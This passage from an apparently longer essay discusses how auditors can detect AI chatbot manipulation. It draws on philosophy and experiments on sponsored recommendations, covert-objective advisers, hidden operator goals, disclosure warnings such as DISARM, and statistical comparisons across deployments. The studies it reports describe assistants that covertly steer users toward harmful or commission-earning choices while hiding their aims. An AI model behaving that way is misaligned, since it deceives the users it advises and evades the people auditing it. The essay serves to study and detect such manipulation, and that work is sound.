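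Even this experiment can't show which people the chatbot steered. About 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance, so the steering probably accounts for roughly two thirds of the sponsored choices ((61.2 − 20) / 61.2), but those choices look exactly the same as the other third.

Finally, an influence might engage the hearer's reasoning but corrupt it. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", and Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason to make them respond badly to their reasons. The victim then does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. In Gorin's example, a government frightens the public before proposing a security law, so that people give too much weight to safety when they consider the law.

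This meaning fits chats best, but the auditor has to compare the hearer's decision with what good reasoning would have recommended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear whether this comparison should use the hearer's own reasons or objective ones, and prudential reasons or moral ones. The hearer's own reasons are the most practical choice, because users often type their goals and worries. If a user says they need their savings in 18 months, the auditor can use that to judge where they put the money.

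### Manipulators who give good reasons

Gorin objects that manipulation doesn't have to bypass or damage anyone's reasoning. He gives a counterexample to each of several increasingly broad interpretations of the claim that it must. A sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to win religious votes doesn't bypass the voters' reasoning, because the plan depends on their inferring that he is like them. A doctor who doesn't want to give a scarce treatment to a 90-year-old patient tells her the death rate instead of the survival rate, and she declines it. The doctor exploits a weakness that was already in her thinking, without directly interfering with it.

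Since one could still say that the hearers in both cases reasoned badly, Gorin adds a case in which the hearer reasons well. A speaker plans to tell someone an enormous lie in two months and prepares by giving them sensible advice, sound arguments and claims that are easy to verify. Just before the two months are up, the speaker has to leave the country and never tells the lie. The hearer had good reasons to trust the speaker and made good decisions based on the advice, but would reasonably feel manipulated if they found the plan in the speaker's diary.

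Philosophers who connect manipulation with bypassed reason could reply in several ways. Radim Belohrad's view that manipulators hide their real intentions covers the planned lie. Renzo's view doesn't obviously cover it, but a defender could say that the scheme was manipulative and the advice wasn't, just as buying a crowbar for a burglary isn't yet burglary. That reply seems reasonable if the speaker never tells the lie.

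The reply is less convincing if the speaker stays and tells the lie, because the good advice then makes the lie work. An assistant could do the same by giving excellent advice for a month and then recommending a product that earns its operator money. A coder who read only the first month's transcripts would see a user reasoning well from good evidence. Evidence of good reasoning therefore can't rule out manipulation, though it makes some kinds less likely.

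### Nagging, charm and trust

The criterion also misses some more ordinary cases. A parent who gives in to nagging may have reasoned correctly that some quiet is worth it. A teenager who accepts a cigarette to keep a group of friends may have weighed the consequences, and a person who does a favour for a charming colleague may know exactly why. Renzo could reply that these people act for the wrong reasons, but the idea of bypassing doesn't by itself explain why keeping one's friends is a wrong reason. It is simpler to accept that the criterion covers only some kinds of manipulation and to use the check for techniques to identify nagging.

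Its false positives are more troublesome because they include so much of everyday life. Klenk gives two examples, counting conscious deliberation as reasoning:

- People often accept what a credible source tells them without thinking it over.
- People use quick rules of thumb, such as guessing that the city they have heard of is larger than the one they haven't. The rule is sensible as long as famous cities tend to be larger.

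Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may persuade people without informing them, and someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine how something would feel. Neither is obviously manipulative. One could count suitable emotions as part of reason, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one would then have to say which emotional appeals are suitable, which is close to the original question of which appeals are manipulative.

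A patient who accepts a doctor's advice immediately may still be responding to reasons, provided they would stop trusting the doctor if they learned that a drug company pays the doctor for each prescription. On this view, the auditor should ask whether the hearer's belief would change if the reasons for it did, rather than whether the hearer deliberated during the conversation. This question is better, but answering it usually requires contact with the hearer.

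### Signs in the user's messages

An auditor with only a transcript can look at the user's messages. Five kinds of sign in them seem relevant, but each can mislead.

A question such as "what are the fees?" suggests that a user is still weighing the decision, but people usually ask "where do I sign up?" after they have decided. Coders should therefore note what an answer to each question could have changed.

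**Objections** show that the user has thought of something on the other side, but they also reflect what the user believed at the start. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) describes an experiment with a chatbot that argued for public policies. People who had supported the policy less beforehand reported more counterarguing. People who already agree have less to object to, and someone who objects a lot may be defending an opinion they have never examined.

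**Reasons restated in the user's own words** are probably the best sign that the user's reasoning wasn't bypassed, because the user has to understand a reason to rephrase it. But a fluent writer can produce reasons for a choice made on other grounds. A restatement is better evidence if it adds something the assistant didn't supply, such as "and I won't need the money until I retire". This could still be a rationalization, but the user has at least connected the advice to their own life.

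**Agreement without a reason** is very weak evidence that the user's reasoning was bypassed, since most people see no need to explain themselves to a chatbot. Suppose half of the users who accept some advice have weighed it properly. If 60% of them reply with something like "ok, thanks", and 80% of the others do, then such a reply raises the probability that the user did not weigh the advice properly from 50% to only 57% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)).

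A user who **adopts advice verbatim** may have handed over the decision, or the advice may have been right. For example, a user given the correct dose of a medicine should repeat it exactly. Copying is more worrying when the user had mentioned something that should have changed the advice, such as an allergy, and neither side returned to it.

If the log records times, they can occasionally show that a user didn't deliberate. A user who accepts 400 words of advice after four seconds hasn't had time to read it properly or weigh it.

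### How well the signs predict belief change

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* partly tests this. Researchers analysed 1,927 messages that 238 people sent to a manipulative assistant while an interface warned them about its tactics. Three coders, who had first refined their categories together, sorted the users' messages in a trial set of 20 conversations and agreed with an alpha of 0.82. When two of the researchers labelled the assistant's tactics in 100 replies, their kappa was only between 0.35 and 0.49. The coders' preparation may explain their higher agreement, but it may also be easier to agree that a user has objected than that an assistant has manipulated.

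About 40% of the messages showed no resistance. Another 28% argued with the content of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the assistant's motives. People with a larger share of unresisting messages tended to move further toward the belief the assistant was promoting (a correlation of 0.28, or about 8% of the variation between people). People who argued with the content more tended to move slightly less toward it (a correlation of −0.13, or less than 2% of the variation). Challenging the assistant's motives had no reliable connection with the direction of the change.

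These correlations are too weak to support a judgement about one user. They also don't show that resisting helped, because people who were harder to persuade may have argued more. Some of the categories are questionable. The coders treated a request for specific advice as an attempt to regulate the assistant's behaviour, and one of their examples is a user who asks it to name particular stocks, though that user may already have decided to buy.

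A larger problem is that the study compared the signs with belief change rather than deliberation. Someone can change their mind completely after thinking hard, or keep the same view after refusing to think, so belief change doesn't show whether they deliberated. Wardle and colleagues similarly say that research on persuasive chatbots measures changes in attitude but not how people evaluate claims. They suggest having people think aloud as they chat, tracking their eye movements, recording whether they verify what they read, and interviewing them afterwards. An auditor could adapt this to test the signs by asking volunteers to think aloud during a chat, then checking whether coders who see only the typed messages can tell who weighed the advice.

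### Asking for reasons later

A company that can contact its users can, with their consent, ask them why they decided as they did. The first question should be open, such as "what made you choose this?", and come before any mention of manipulation, which might suggest an answer. The interviewer can then ask what would have changed the user's mind. If the decision was to make a risky investment, "nothing" is a more worrying answer than "if I'd needed the money sooner".

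The answers show which reasons the user accepts now, which may not be the reasons that persuaded them at the time. People also can't report an influence they never noticed. In the e-book experiment, the share of people who reported any bias fell to 14.6% when the chatbot had instructions to hide its persuasion, although 40.7% still chose a sponsored book. Reports from the minority who noticed bias are still useful. Salvi and colleagues found that 68.0% of them correctly identified what the hidden persuader had promoted, and 80.1% of those who noticed bias did so when the chatbot persuaded more openly.

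### Disclosing the technique

The auditor can test Strudler's idea directly by telling the hearer what the persuader did and then asking again about the belief or decision, instead of relying on the hearer's account. The belief or decision should survive if it rests on reasons the hearer accepts, and weaken if it depended on the hearer not knowing about the technique.

Salvi and colleagues ran a similar test. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead, and 30% to 39% kept the book, depending on the group. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuading chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. So in the persuading chatbot groups, roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up, on balance.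 These figures include people who hadn't chosen a sponsored book, so the effect on those who had may have been larger.

The result is harder to interpret because the rate also fell by 5.0 points in a group that had been warned from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and had seen "Sponsored" labels next to them. Many in this group may not have taken in the warning. Or people may have given up a book they still wanted because they resented the steering, in which case the test overstates how much their choices had depended on the technique.

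More evidence comes from experiments that disclosed the persuasion before or during the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies and was instructed to use facts and hide its goal. When people saw no disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made practically no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

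People may be able to resist persuasion without knowing what the persuader is doing. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short notice that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasize one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in political attitudes by about 48%. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

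Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible, and everyone talked to the flattering chatbot, so the study doesn't show how much it influenced people in the first place. People who saw the banner also felt just as understood and cared for, and that feeling may be how the flattery influenced them.

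The experiments show that the test can produce both false positives and false negatives. The policy chatbot had instructions to argue with facts, yet about half of its effect disappeared when people learned its purpose. Disclosure gives hearers new evidence about the speaker, and it is good reasoning to give less weight to facts from a one-sided source. A belief can therefore weaken even though the persuader worked through the hearer's reasoning. A flattered user's belief can also survive disclosure, because knowing about flattery doesn't stop it from working.

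If a belief weakens when the hearer learns the persuader's aim or method, that is good evidence that not knowing it helped produce the belief, but much weaker evidence that the persuasion corrupted the hearer's reasoning. An auditor using this test should also run it on a comparison group of people who had a balanced conversation on the same subject, to learn how many change their minds just because they were asked twice.

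### The DISARM experiment

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests a much more detailed kind of disclosure. In the study, 488 Americans asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. About half of them used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupts after the assistant's third reply to warn that the assistant may be manipulative. From then on, DISARM puts a tag under every reply that contains a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant words and shows an explanation of how they may influence the reader and what aim they may serve.

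People with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the assistant was promoting. Those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78% less. They also trusted the assistant's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0. Both groups became more confident in their beliefs by about the same amount, so the warnings didn't simply make people less sure in general.

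This is the largest reduction among these experiments, but it is hard to interpret because DISARM revealed the tactics, explained them and exposed the hidden aims, and the researchers didn't test these separately. People who learn that an adviser is secretly working against them have a good reason to ignore the advice, whatever they think of its wording. The researchers also didn't measure beliefs just before the first warning, so it's unclear whether DISARM reversed earlier changes or prevented later ones. At the end, they told everyone about the assistant's aim and asked again about the quality of the advice. They didn't ask again about the belief itself, which a full disclosure test would require.

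DISARM also had information that an auditor won't have, because its interface read the tactic and aim of each reply from a plan the assistant made before writing it. When the researchers had a language model identify tactics and aims from the text alone, it agreed with human coders barely more than chance would predict (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11). The experiment shows that accurate warnings can protect people, but nobody has shown that DISARM could produce such warnings for an ordinary assistant.

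### What the investor's replies show

The user in the funds conversation gives mixed signs.

| Sign | In the conversation | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The user asks how the two funds have done | It comes before any persuasion |
| Objection | The growth fund sounds a lot riskier | The user drops it after a reply that doesn't address it |
| Reasons in the user's own words | None | Many people don't type their reasons |
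| Agreement without a reason | The advice "makes sense" | This could refer to the returns, to regret or to catching up with friends |
| Advice adopted verbatim | No, the assistant never suggested a figure | The user may have weighed the amount, or just halved the original 60% |

The order of events is more informative than any single row. The user raised a relevant worry, got no information about it and then agreed. This is some evidence that, by the user's own standard, their reasoning was corrupted, since they seem to have stopped considering something that mattered to them. But they may have decided, without saying so, that the risk was acceptable.

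If the platform can contact the user, it should first ask how they arrived at 30%. It can then point out that the assistant answered a question about risk by mentioning their friends, and ask whether they would still choose the same split. It should disclose the commission next and the 35% loss last, repeating the question each time. If it revealed everything at once, it couldn't tell which fact changed the user's mind. A user who moves money back after hearing about the friends probably now thinks they gave that remark too much weight. A user who moves it after hearing about the commission may simply have stopped trusting the assistant, and one who moves it only after hearing about the 35% loss lacked evidence. A user who keeps $700 in the growth fund throughout has endorsed the decision, though they may have found their reasons for it after the chat.

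## Looking for a hidden aim across many conversations

The investment platform knows about its commission and can tell the user. An outside auditor usually doesn't know about it and can rarely infer it from one conversation. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that mentions a particular brand of appliance without disclosing that the brand is a sponsor. An assistant with no sponsor might recommend the same appliance. But if the assistant names that brand in thousands of recipes and a version without the sponsor seldom does, the auditor has evidence, which no single recipe could provide, that the assistant aims to promote the brand.

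### How much one reply gives away

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single reply reveals. They wrote 540 everyday two-option decisions, such as whether an airline customer should take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. They asked each of 15 models 20 times what it would recommend without any commercial goal, and kept a decision only if the model clearly preferred one option. Then they wrote the other option into the operator's instructions as the goal. Because the goal always went against the model's own preference, a rise in replies steering toward it was good evidence that the instructions had caused the rise.

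Two annotators read replies that steered the customer and judged whether an operator's goal was behind them. Guessing would have been right about half the time. When the assistant wasn't instructed to hide its goal, the annotators were right 64% and 80% of the time. When it was instructed to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, they were right 56% and 66% of the time, on only 50 replies.

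Software can do better if it has been trained on examples of hidden goals. A classifier trained only on unconcealed goals scored 53 on hidden ones in models it had not seen before, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Adding hidden goals to its training examples raised the score to 84, so the wording may contain traces of the aim. But an auditor doesn't know how a given operator hides its goals, and in related tests the classifier scored 14 to 20 points lower on a style of hiding it hadn't been trained on.

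An auditor can learn more from the rate of steering across many replies than from a single reply. The nine open-source models steered customers toward the chosen option in 13.9% of replies without a goal and 26.2% with a hidden one. If an auditor starts out 50% sure that an assistant has such a goal, one steering reply raises that to only 65% (26.2 / (26.2 + 13.9)). In 200 replies, though, the auditor would expect about 52 steering replies with the goal and 28 without it, and chance would seldom make the two cases hard to tell apart. The auditor has to know how often the assistant would steer people that way without the goal to make this comparison.

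### Intent without a mind

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that a definition of AI manipulation might include:

- **Incentive:** influencing people would increase the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system's behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning toward some objective.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
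- **Harm:** the influence leaves people worse off.

A system can have an incentive to manipulate people without acting on it. A video recommender whose reward is viewing time would benefit from getting users hooked, but it may never learn how, perhaps because it has too little data. A system can also manipulate people without an incentive, as when a language model imitates manipulative dialogue from novels in its training data. Carroll and colleagues therefore argue that an auditor has to look at the whole training setup, not only the objective.

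Their definition of intent makes no claim about whether the system has a mind, and they add that designers remain responsible for what it does. The definition separates accidental behaviour from a systematic pattern that serves some outcome. A log of a thousand conversations can show this difference, which may not be visible in a single one.

A pattern alone is weaker evidence than the definition requires. An assistant that had learned from brochures promoting the growth fund might recommend it repeatedly without planning anything. Carroll and colleagues discuss a stricter test, from work by Zachary Kenton and others, in which an auditor changes how the system's actions affect the world and checks whether its behaviour adapts. An auditor with access to the investment assistant could change its instructions so that the steady fund pays the commission instead of the growth fund. If the assistant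 then starts recommending the steady fund, the brochures can't explain the switch. The switch would also be evidence of indifference in Klenk's sense, because the users' reasons for choosing either fund haven't changed.

### Advisers with a covert objective

The best reason to look for a direction as well as techniques comes from *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 233 people. Each participant considered three hypothetical decisions. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

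All three advisers ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to help the user. The second had a covert objective and earned 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the good one. The third had the same objective plus a list of 11 manipulative strategies, with examples. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the good one.

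| Adviser | Products: to a harmful option | Products: to the good option | Emotional problems: to a harmful option | Emotional problems: to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Covert objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Covert objective and strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The covert objective had a large effect, which adding the strategies barely changed. The journal PNAS published the experiment in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published version reports that the covert objective multiplied the odds of preferring a harmful option by roughly 5 to 8. The probability rises by a smaller factor than the odds, so multiplying the odds by 5 turns a 20% chance into about 56%.

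The experiment leaves open whether techniques matter. The adviser given the objective but no list of strategies still had the user's personality profile, and was told to consider the user's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy before replying, so it could have used much the same techniques. The comparison between the two covert advisers is also imprecise. With 114 product decisions for each, the effect of the list could plausibly be anything from adding about 11 percentage points to taking away about 14, and the true uncertainty is larger because each person made three decisions.

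The experiment does undermine audits that check only for well-known techniques. Sabour and colleagues classified the replies of the adviser that had the list. Urgency, guilt and gaslighting together made up only 8.5% of its replies about products. Its three most common strategies in those replies were associating the harmful option with pleasant feelings (29.8%), diverting attention from drawbacks (23.1%) and presenting disadvantages as benefits (15.8%). A coder could easily mistake any of these for ordinary enthusiasm. Well-known techniques should therefore count as evidence when they appear, but their absence doesn't show that an assistant has no hidden aim.

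Users' favorable opinions also don't show that an adviser has no hidden aim. Among people choosing products, 86.8% of those with the covert adviser called it helpful, as did 78.9% of those whose adviser also had the strategies. Unprompted, 13.2% of the first group and 28.9% of the second mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The strategies may have made the motive easier to notice, but this difference could be due to chance.

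An assistant can steer people using only honest arguments. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. At each of four decisions in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists followed the agent 86% of the time. A coder reading any one of these conversations would see sound reasons for a reasonable choice. The researchers could detect the influence only because they knew how the coin had landed and could compare specialists whose agents had favoured different options.

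### Comparing deployments

To look for a shared direction, the auditor compares places where the suspected interest exists with places where it doesn't:

1. State whose interest the advice might serve, and which advice would serve it.
2. Find deployments of the assistant with and without that interest.
3. Match the conversations by user and topic.
4. Code which option the assistant favoured, without telling the coders which deployment each conversation came from.
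5. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

The auditor should write down the suspected interest before looking at the results. Someone who checks 20 products at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that the assistant seems to favour, even if it treats them all fairly.

Coding which option the assistant favoured is also easier than coding manipulation. In Jiang and colleagues' data, agreement between two judge models was higher on whether a reply steered the customer toward the goal (alpha 0.85) than on whether it exploited what the customer had disclosed (alpha 0.60). Agreement between two people who labelled 300 replies was also higher for steering (kappa 0.90) than for exploiting (kappa 0.69).

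Auditors can match cases most closely when they can run the same case twice. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) does this for travel bookings with simulated customers. One model writes a sales message as a travel agency that earns commission. Another reads it as the traveller, and a fixed formula converts the traveller's impressions into a decision to accept or decline. For comparison, the same traveller is also shown the same package described in a plain factual template. Across 143 such pairs, the commission message led to 11 more acceptances, a difference of 7.69 percentage points.

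Part of that gap may come from livelier prose rather than the commission, because the template was plainer than what an honest assistant would write. A better comparison would use the same assistant with only the commission removed from its instructions. Liu also chose cases where the traveller was close to undecided, so the gap would probably be smaller among ordinary customers.

### 58% against 50%

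Suppose an auditor has 4,000 conversations in which users asked about the two funds. The assistant recommended the growth fund in 1,160 (58%) of the 2,000 conversations where the operator earned a commission on it, and in 1,000 (50%) of the 2,000 where the operator earned none.

If the commission made no difference, the best estimate of the rate in both groups would be 54% (2,160 / 4,000). The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two such groups varies by chance, would be √(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)), or about 0.0158. The observed gap of 0.08 is about 5.1 standard errors (z ≈ 5.1). Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a million comparisons. The data are compatible with a true gap of roughly 5 to 11 percentage points.

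This calculation treats every conversation as independent. If each user had four conversations and the advice in them tended to be similar (a correlation of 0.5), z would fall to about 3.2. That would still be strong evidence, but a smaller gap might no longer be statistically significant after the correction.

The result is strong evidence that the assistant favours the growth fund more often where the operator earns commission, but it is very little evidence about any one conversation. Even if the commission caused the whole gap and never turned a recommendation away from the fund, it would account for only 160 of the 1,160 recommendations, or about 14%. The other 1,000 users would have received the same recommendation anyway. The auditor cannot tell from the comparison which group includes the user who moved $300 into the growth fund.

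The gap also doesn't show that the advice was worse. Perhaps the growth fund suits 58% of these users, and the assistant without the commission is too cautious. A gap of zero wouldn't rule out a hidden aim either, because the comparison can't detect an aim that affects both groups equally. For example, if the developer trained the model to keep people chatting, every operator's version may do so. Small effects are also easy to miss. With 2,000 conversations in each group, a gap of 2 points gives a z of only about 1.3, and the auditor would need about 9,800 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

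### When the users differ

A different mix of users could also produce the same result. Suppose the commission has no effect, and the assistant recommends the growth fund to 70% of people who can leave their money alone for ten years and to 30% of people who will need it sooner. The operator that earns the commission happens to attract more people who can wait.

| Users | With commission | Without commission |
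|---|---|---|
| Can wait ten years | 980 of 1,400 (70%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Need the money sooner | 180 of 600 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| All | 1,160 of 2,000 (58%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |

The totals give the same z of 5.1, but the gap disappears within each row. If the commission were affecting the advice, the assistant would favour the growth fund more often with the commission than without it, even among people with similar plans.

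The auditor should match users on what they wrote before the assistant's first reply. If a user says "I'm fine with some risk" after hearing about the growth fund's returns, the assistant may have caused that attitude, and matching on it would hide part of the effect. Matching also can't correct for facts that users never typed, such as their savings. If the auditor can send the same opening messages to both versions of the assistant, differences between users no longer matter, but this tests only the first reply, because a real user's next message would depend on that reply.

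Researchers can also use matched messages to check whether an assistant pushes harder when a user reveals a weakness. Jiang and colleagues paired customers who said money was extremely tight with otherwise identical customers who said it was not an issue, then compared how much the goal changed the replies to each. In the open-source models, a goal that the assistant didn't have to hide increased its use of the customer's finances as leverage by 10.4 points more for customers short of money. When the assistant had to hide the goal, the difference was 10.2 points. The corresponding difference between customers who said they were anxious and those who said they were calm fell from 6.7 points to 0.4 when the goal was hidden, possibly because it is hard to use someone's anxiety as leverage while sounding neutral.

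An auditor of the investment assistant could do the same with users who say they feel behind their friends. If that remark makes the assistant more likely to recommend the growth fund, but only when the operator earns commission, a general preference for growth funds is a poor explanation.

### Records that settle more than transcripts

Sabour and colleagues knew the covert objective in their experiment because they wrote it into the advisers' instructions. An auditor has to ask companies for the equivalent records, and companies have little reason to volunteer them because proof of manipulation would hurt their reputation.

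| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt in force on the date of the conversation | Whether the operator told the assistant to favour something or hide an aim | Whether the assistant obeyed |
| Commissions, sponsorships and sales targets, with dates | Who gained from which advice, and since when | Whether the money influenced the advice |
| Training objective, training data and instructions to human raters | Which behaviour the developer rewarded, or gave the model to imitate | What the model learned from it |
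| Documents the assistant can look up | Whether it was working from one-sided sales material | Who chose the material, and why |
| Results of tests between versions of the prompt | Whether the operator kept a version because it sold more | Whether it sold more by advising people better |

The dates are particularly useful because, if the commission started in March and nothing else changed, the auditor can compare the same assistant before and after. This is usually fairer than comparing two companies' assistants.

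A system prompt with a sales goal is strong evidence of the operator's aim but weaker evidence of what the assistant advised. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, whatever its instructions were, compared with 1.4% when it had no goal. Three Gemini models pushed it in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies when they had a goal and no instruction to hide it. An auditor who has the prompt should therefore still check the log, or run the prompt, to see whether the assistant pushed the goal.

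The records are enough for some purposes. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users a duty of loyalty, like the one a trustee owes a beneficiary, and that a conflict of interest breaches this duty whether or not it causes harm. By that standard, correcting the assistant's replies wouldn't fix the breach, because the conflict would remain. An auditor who wants to know whether the operator influenced the advice still needs the comparison.

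Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals. An auditor could then look up an operator's goal instead of inferring it from the replies. The register would be reliable only if operators told the truth, but the auditor could use it to decide which comparisons to run first.

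## Comparing the conversation with a neutral interlocutor

An assistant may recommend the growth fund more often when its operator earns a commission, but a count of recommendations doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind. Some users ignore advice, and others would have chosen the growth fund after reading about it anywhere. The fourth criterion accounts for the second group because it faults only persuasion that leads people to conclusions they would not have reached with a neutral interlocutor.

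### The belief nobody observes

For one person and one question, the criterion compares two beliefs:

*effect = belief after this conversation − belief the same person would have had after the neutral conversation*

The user in the funds conversation planned to put 60% of their money in the steady fund and ended at 30%, a move of 30 points. If a neutral partner would have brought them to 45%, the effect of the actual conversation is 30 − 45 = −15 points, because half of the move would have happened anyway. But a neutral partner might have mentioned the growth fund's 35% loss and brought the user up to 70%, in which case the effect is −40 points, more than the whole visible change. The change from before to after equals the effect only if the neutral conversation would have left the user where they started.

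The user talked with the assistant and not with a neutral interlocutor, so nobody can observe what the user would have believed after a neutral conversation. Arranging one afterwards wouldn't show this, because the user has already heard the assistant's case. Researchers instead compare groups of people, which gives them an average effect but not the effect on any particular person.

The average change is a poor guide to how much one user will change, because people vary so much. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports that belief changes in earlier experiments by Shen and colleagues had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of about 22 points out of 100. Suppose a neutral conversation about the two funds moved people 15 points toward the growth fund on average, with the same spread and a bell-shaped distribution. About a quarter of them would move 30 points or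 more, as this user did, without any manipulation.

### What counts as neutral

A friend, a leaflet and a panel of experts may all have no stake in which fund someone buys, but each would leave that person with different ideas. The table lists six options for the neutral interlocutor. The shares in the table are hypothetical, and show how much the verdict on the funds conversation could depend on which option is used.

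| Comparison | Share in the steady fund afterwards | Points in question | What the comparison subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 60% | 30 | Changes that would have come with time |
| A chat about travel | 58% | 28 | The effect of using a chatbot and answering the question twice |
| The funds' brochures | 40% | 10 | The effect of the sellers' own information |
| A two-sided briefing | 65% | 35 | The effect of a fair summary |
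| An internet search | 45% | 15 | The effect of whatever the user would have found |
| A deliberative forum | 50% | 20 | The effect of balanced material, experts and other people's views |

The first two comparisons estimate total influence, which is not what the criterion covers. For example, an honest doctor has a large effect compared with silence. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), some participants discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with a language model, while 250 others wrote answers to neutral, open-ended questions about politics. Comparing the two groups also removes the effect of thinking about politics for a while, but not the effect of learning something from the conversation.

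Static information can also be slanted, like the one-sided cards that Akbulut and colleagues used. A two-sided briefing comes closest to a neutral partner, but even a chatbot that declines to take sides may move people. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed obscure political topics with a chatbot that leaned liberal, leaned conservative or was neutral. The neutral one refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a standard political test. Yet on topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, it moved members of both parties in the liberal direction. The liberal chatbot had no detectable effect beyond that, while the conservative one had a large effect in the other direction. A fair account of these topics may favour the liberal side, or the neutral chatbot may not have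 been neutral. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it uses the neutral chatbot as its standard of comparison.

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, show most simply how the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In two nationally representative survey experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, they gave people ChatGPT, Google Search or no help. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but the researchers found no substantive difference between the ChatGPT and Google groups.

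People with different interests will prefer different baselines. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an autonomous car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer can compare this with driving straight on, which would have injured Bob more severely. Bob compares it with a warning, which he says would have let him avoid both the car and the fence. Similarly, a company might compare its assistant's advice with no advice, while a regulator might compare it with honest advice, and they could reach opposite conclusions even if neither made a mistake in the comparison.

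The auditor should therefore choose the baseline before seeing any results, according to what users could reasonably expect. For an investment assistant that presents itself as impartial, the fair comparison is a two-sided briefing, and for a general assistant that people use instead of a search engine, it is the search engine.

### Chatbots and search engines

The best evidence on the last comparison is *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,147 UK residents rated 16 statements, half of them true, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

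Researching a topic strengthened people's belief in true statements relative to false ones by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, compared with topics they had not researched. The difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. Research also shifted people toward progressive positions by 0.23, and chatbots again differed from search by 0.02. An auditor could therefore report that chatbots push people to the left when comparing them with no research, but would report no detectable push when comparing them with search.

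The evidence that chatbots and search have equal effects is weaker than Luettgau and colleagues suggest. They had decided in advance that differences between −0.05 and 0.05 were too small to matter. The plausible values for the difference in knowledge ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers count it as support for equivalence that these values cover the whole negligible range, but showing equivalence would require the plausible values to lie inside that range. The data are consistent with a difference half as large as the effect of doing research at all.

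A second experiment, with 1,711 people, compared an ordinary chatbot with versions instructed to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. The researchers found no difference in how people's beliefs changed. This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' large study of political persuasion, where instructions to persuade had clear effects. One possible reason is that the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side. The researchers analysed belief in true and false statements rather than movement toward the chatbot's side, so pushes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

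The search baseline also changes over time. Many search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so the baseline increasingly contains the kind of text it is used to evaluate. Chatbots change with each release too, as the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* points out. An auditor who uses search as the baseline should run a new comparison instead of relying on one from 2025.

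### Deliberative polls as a standard

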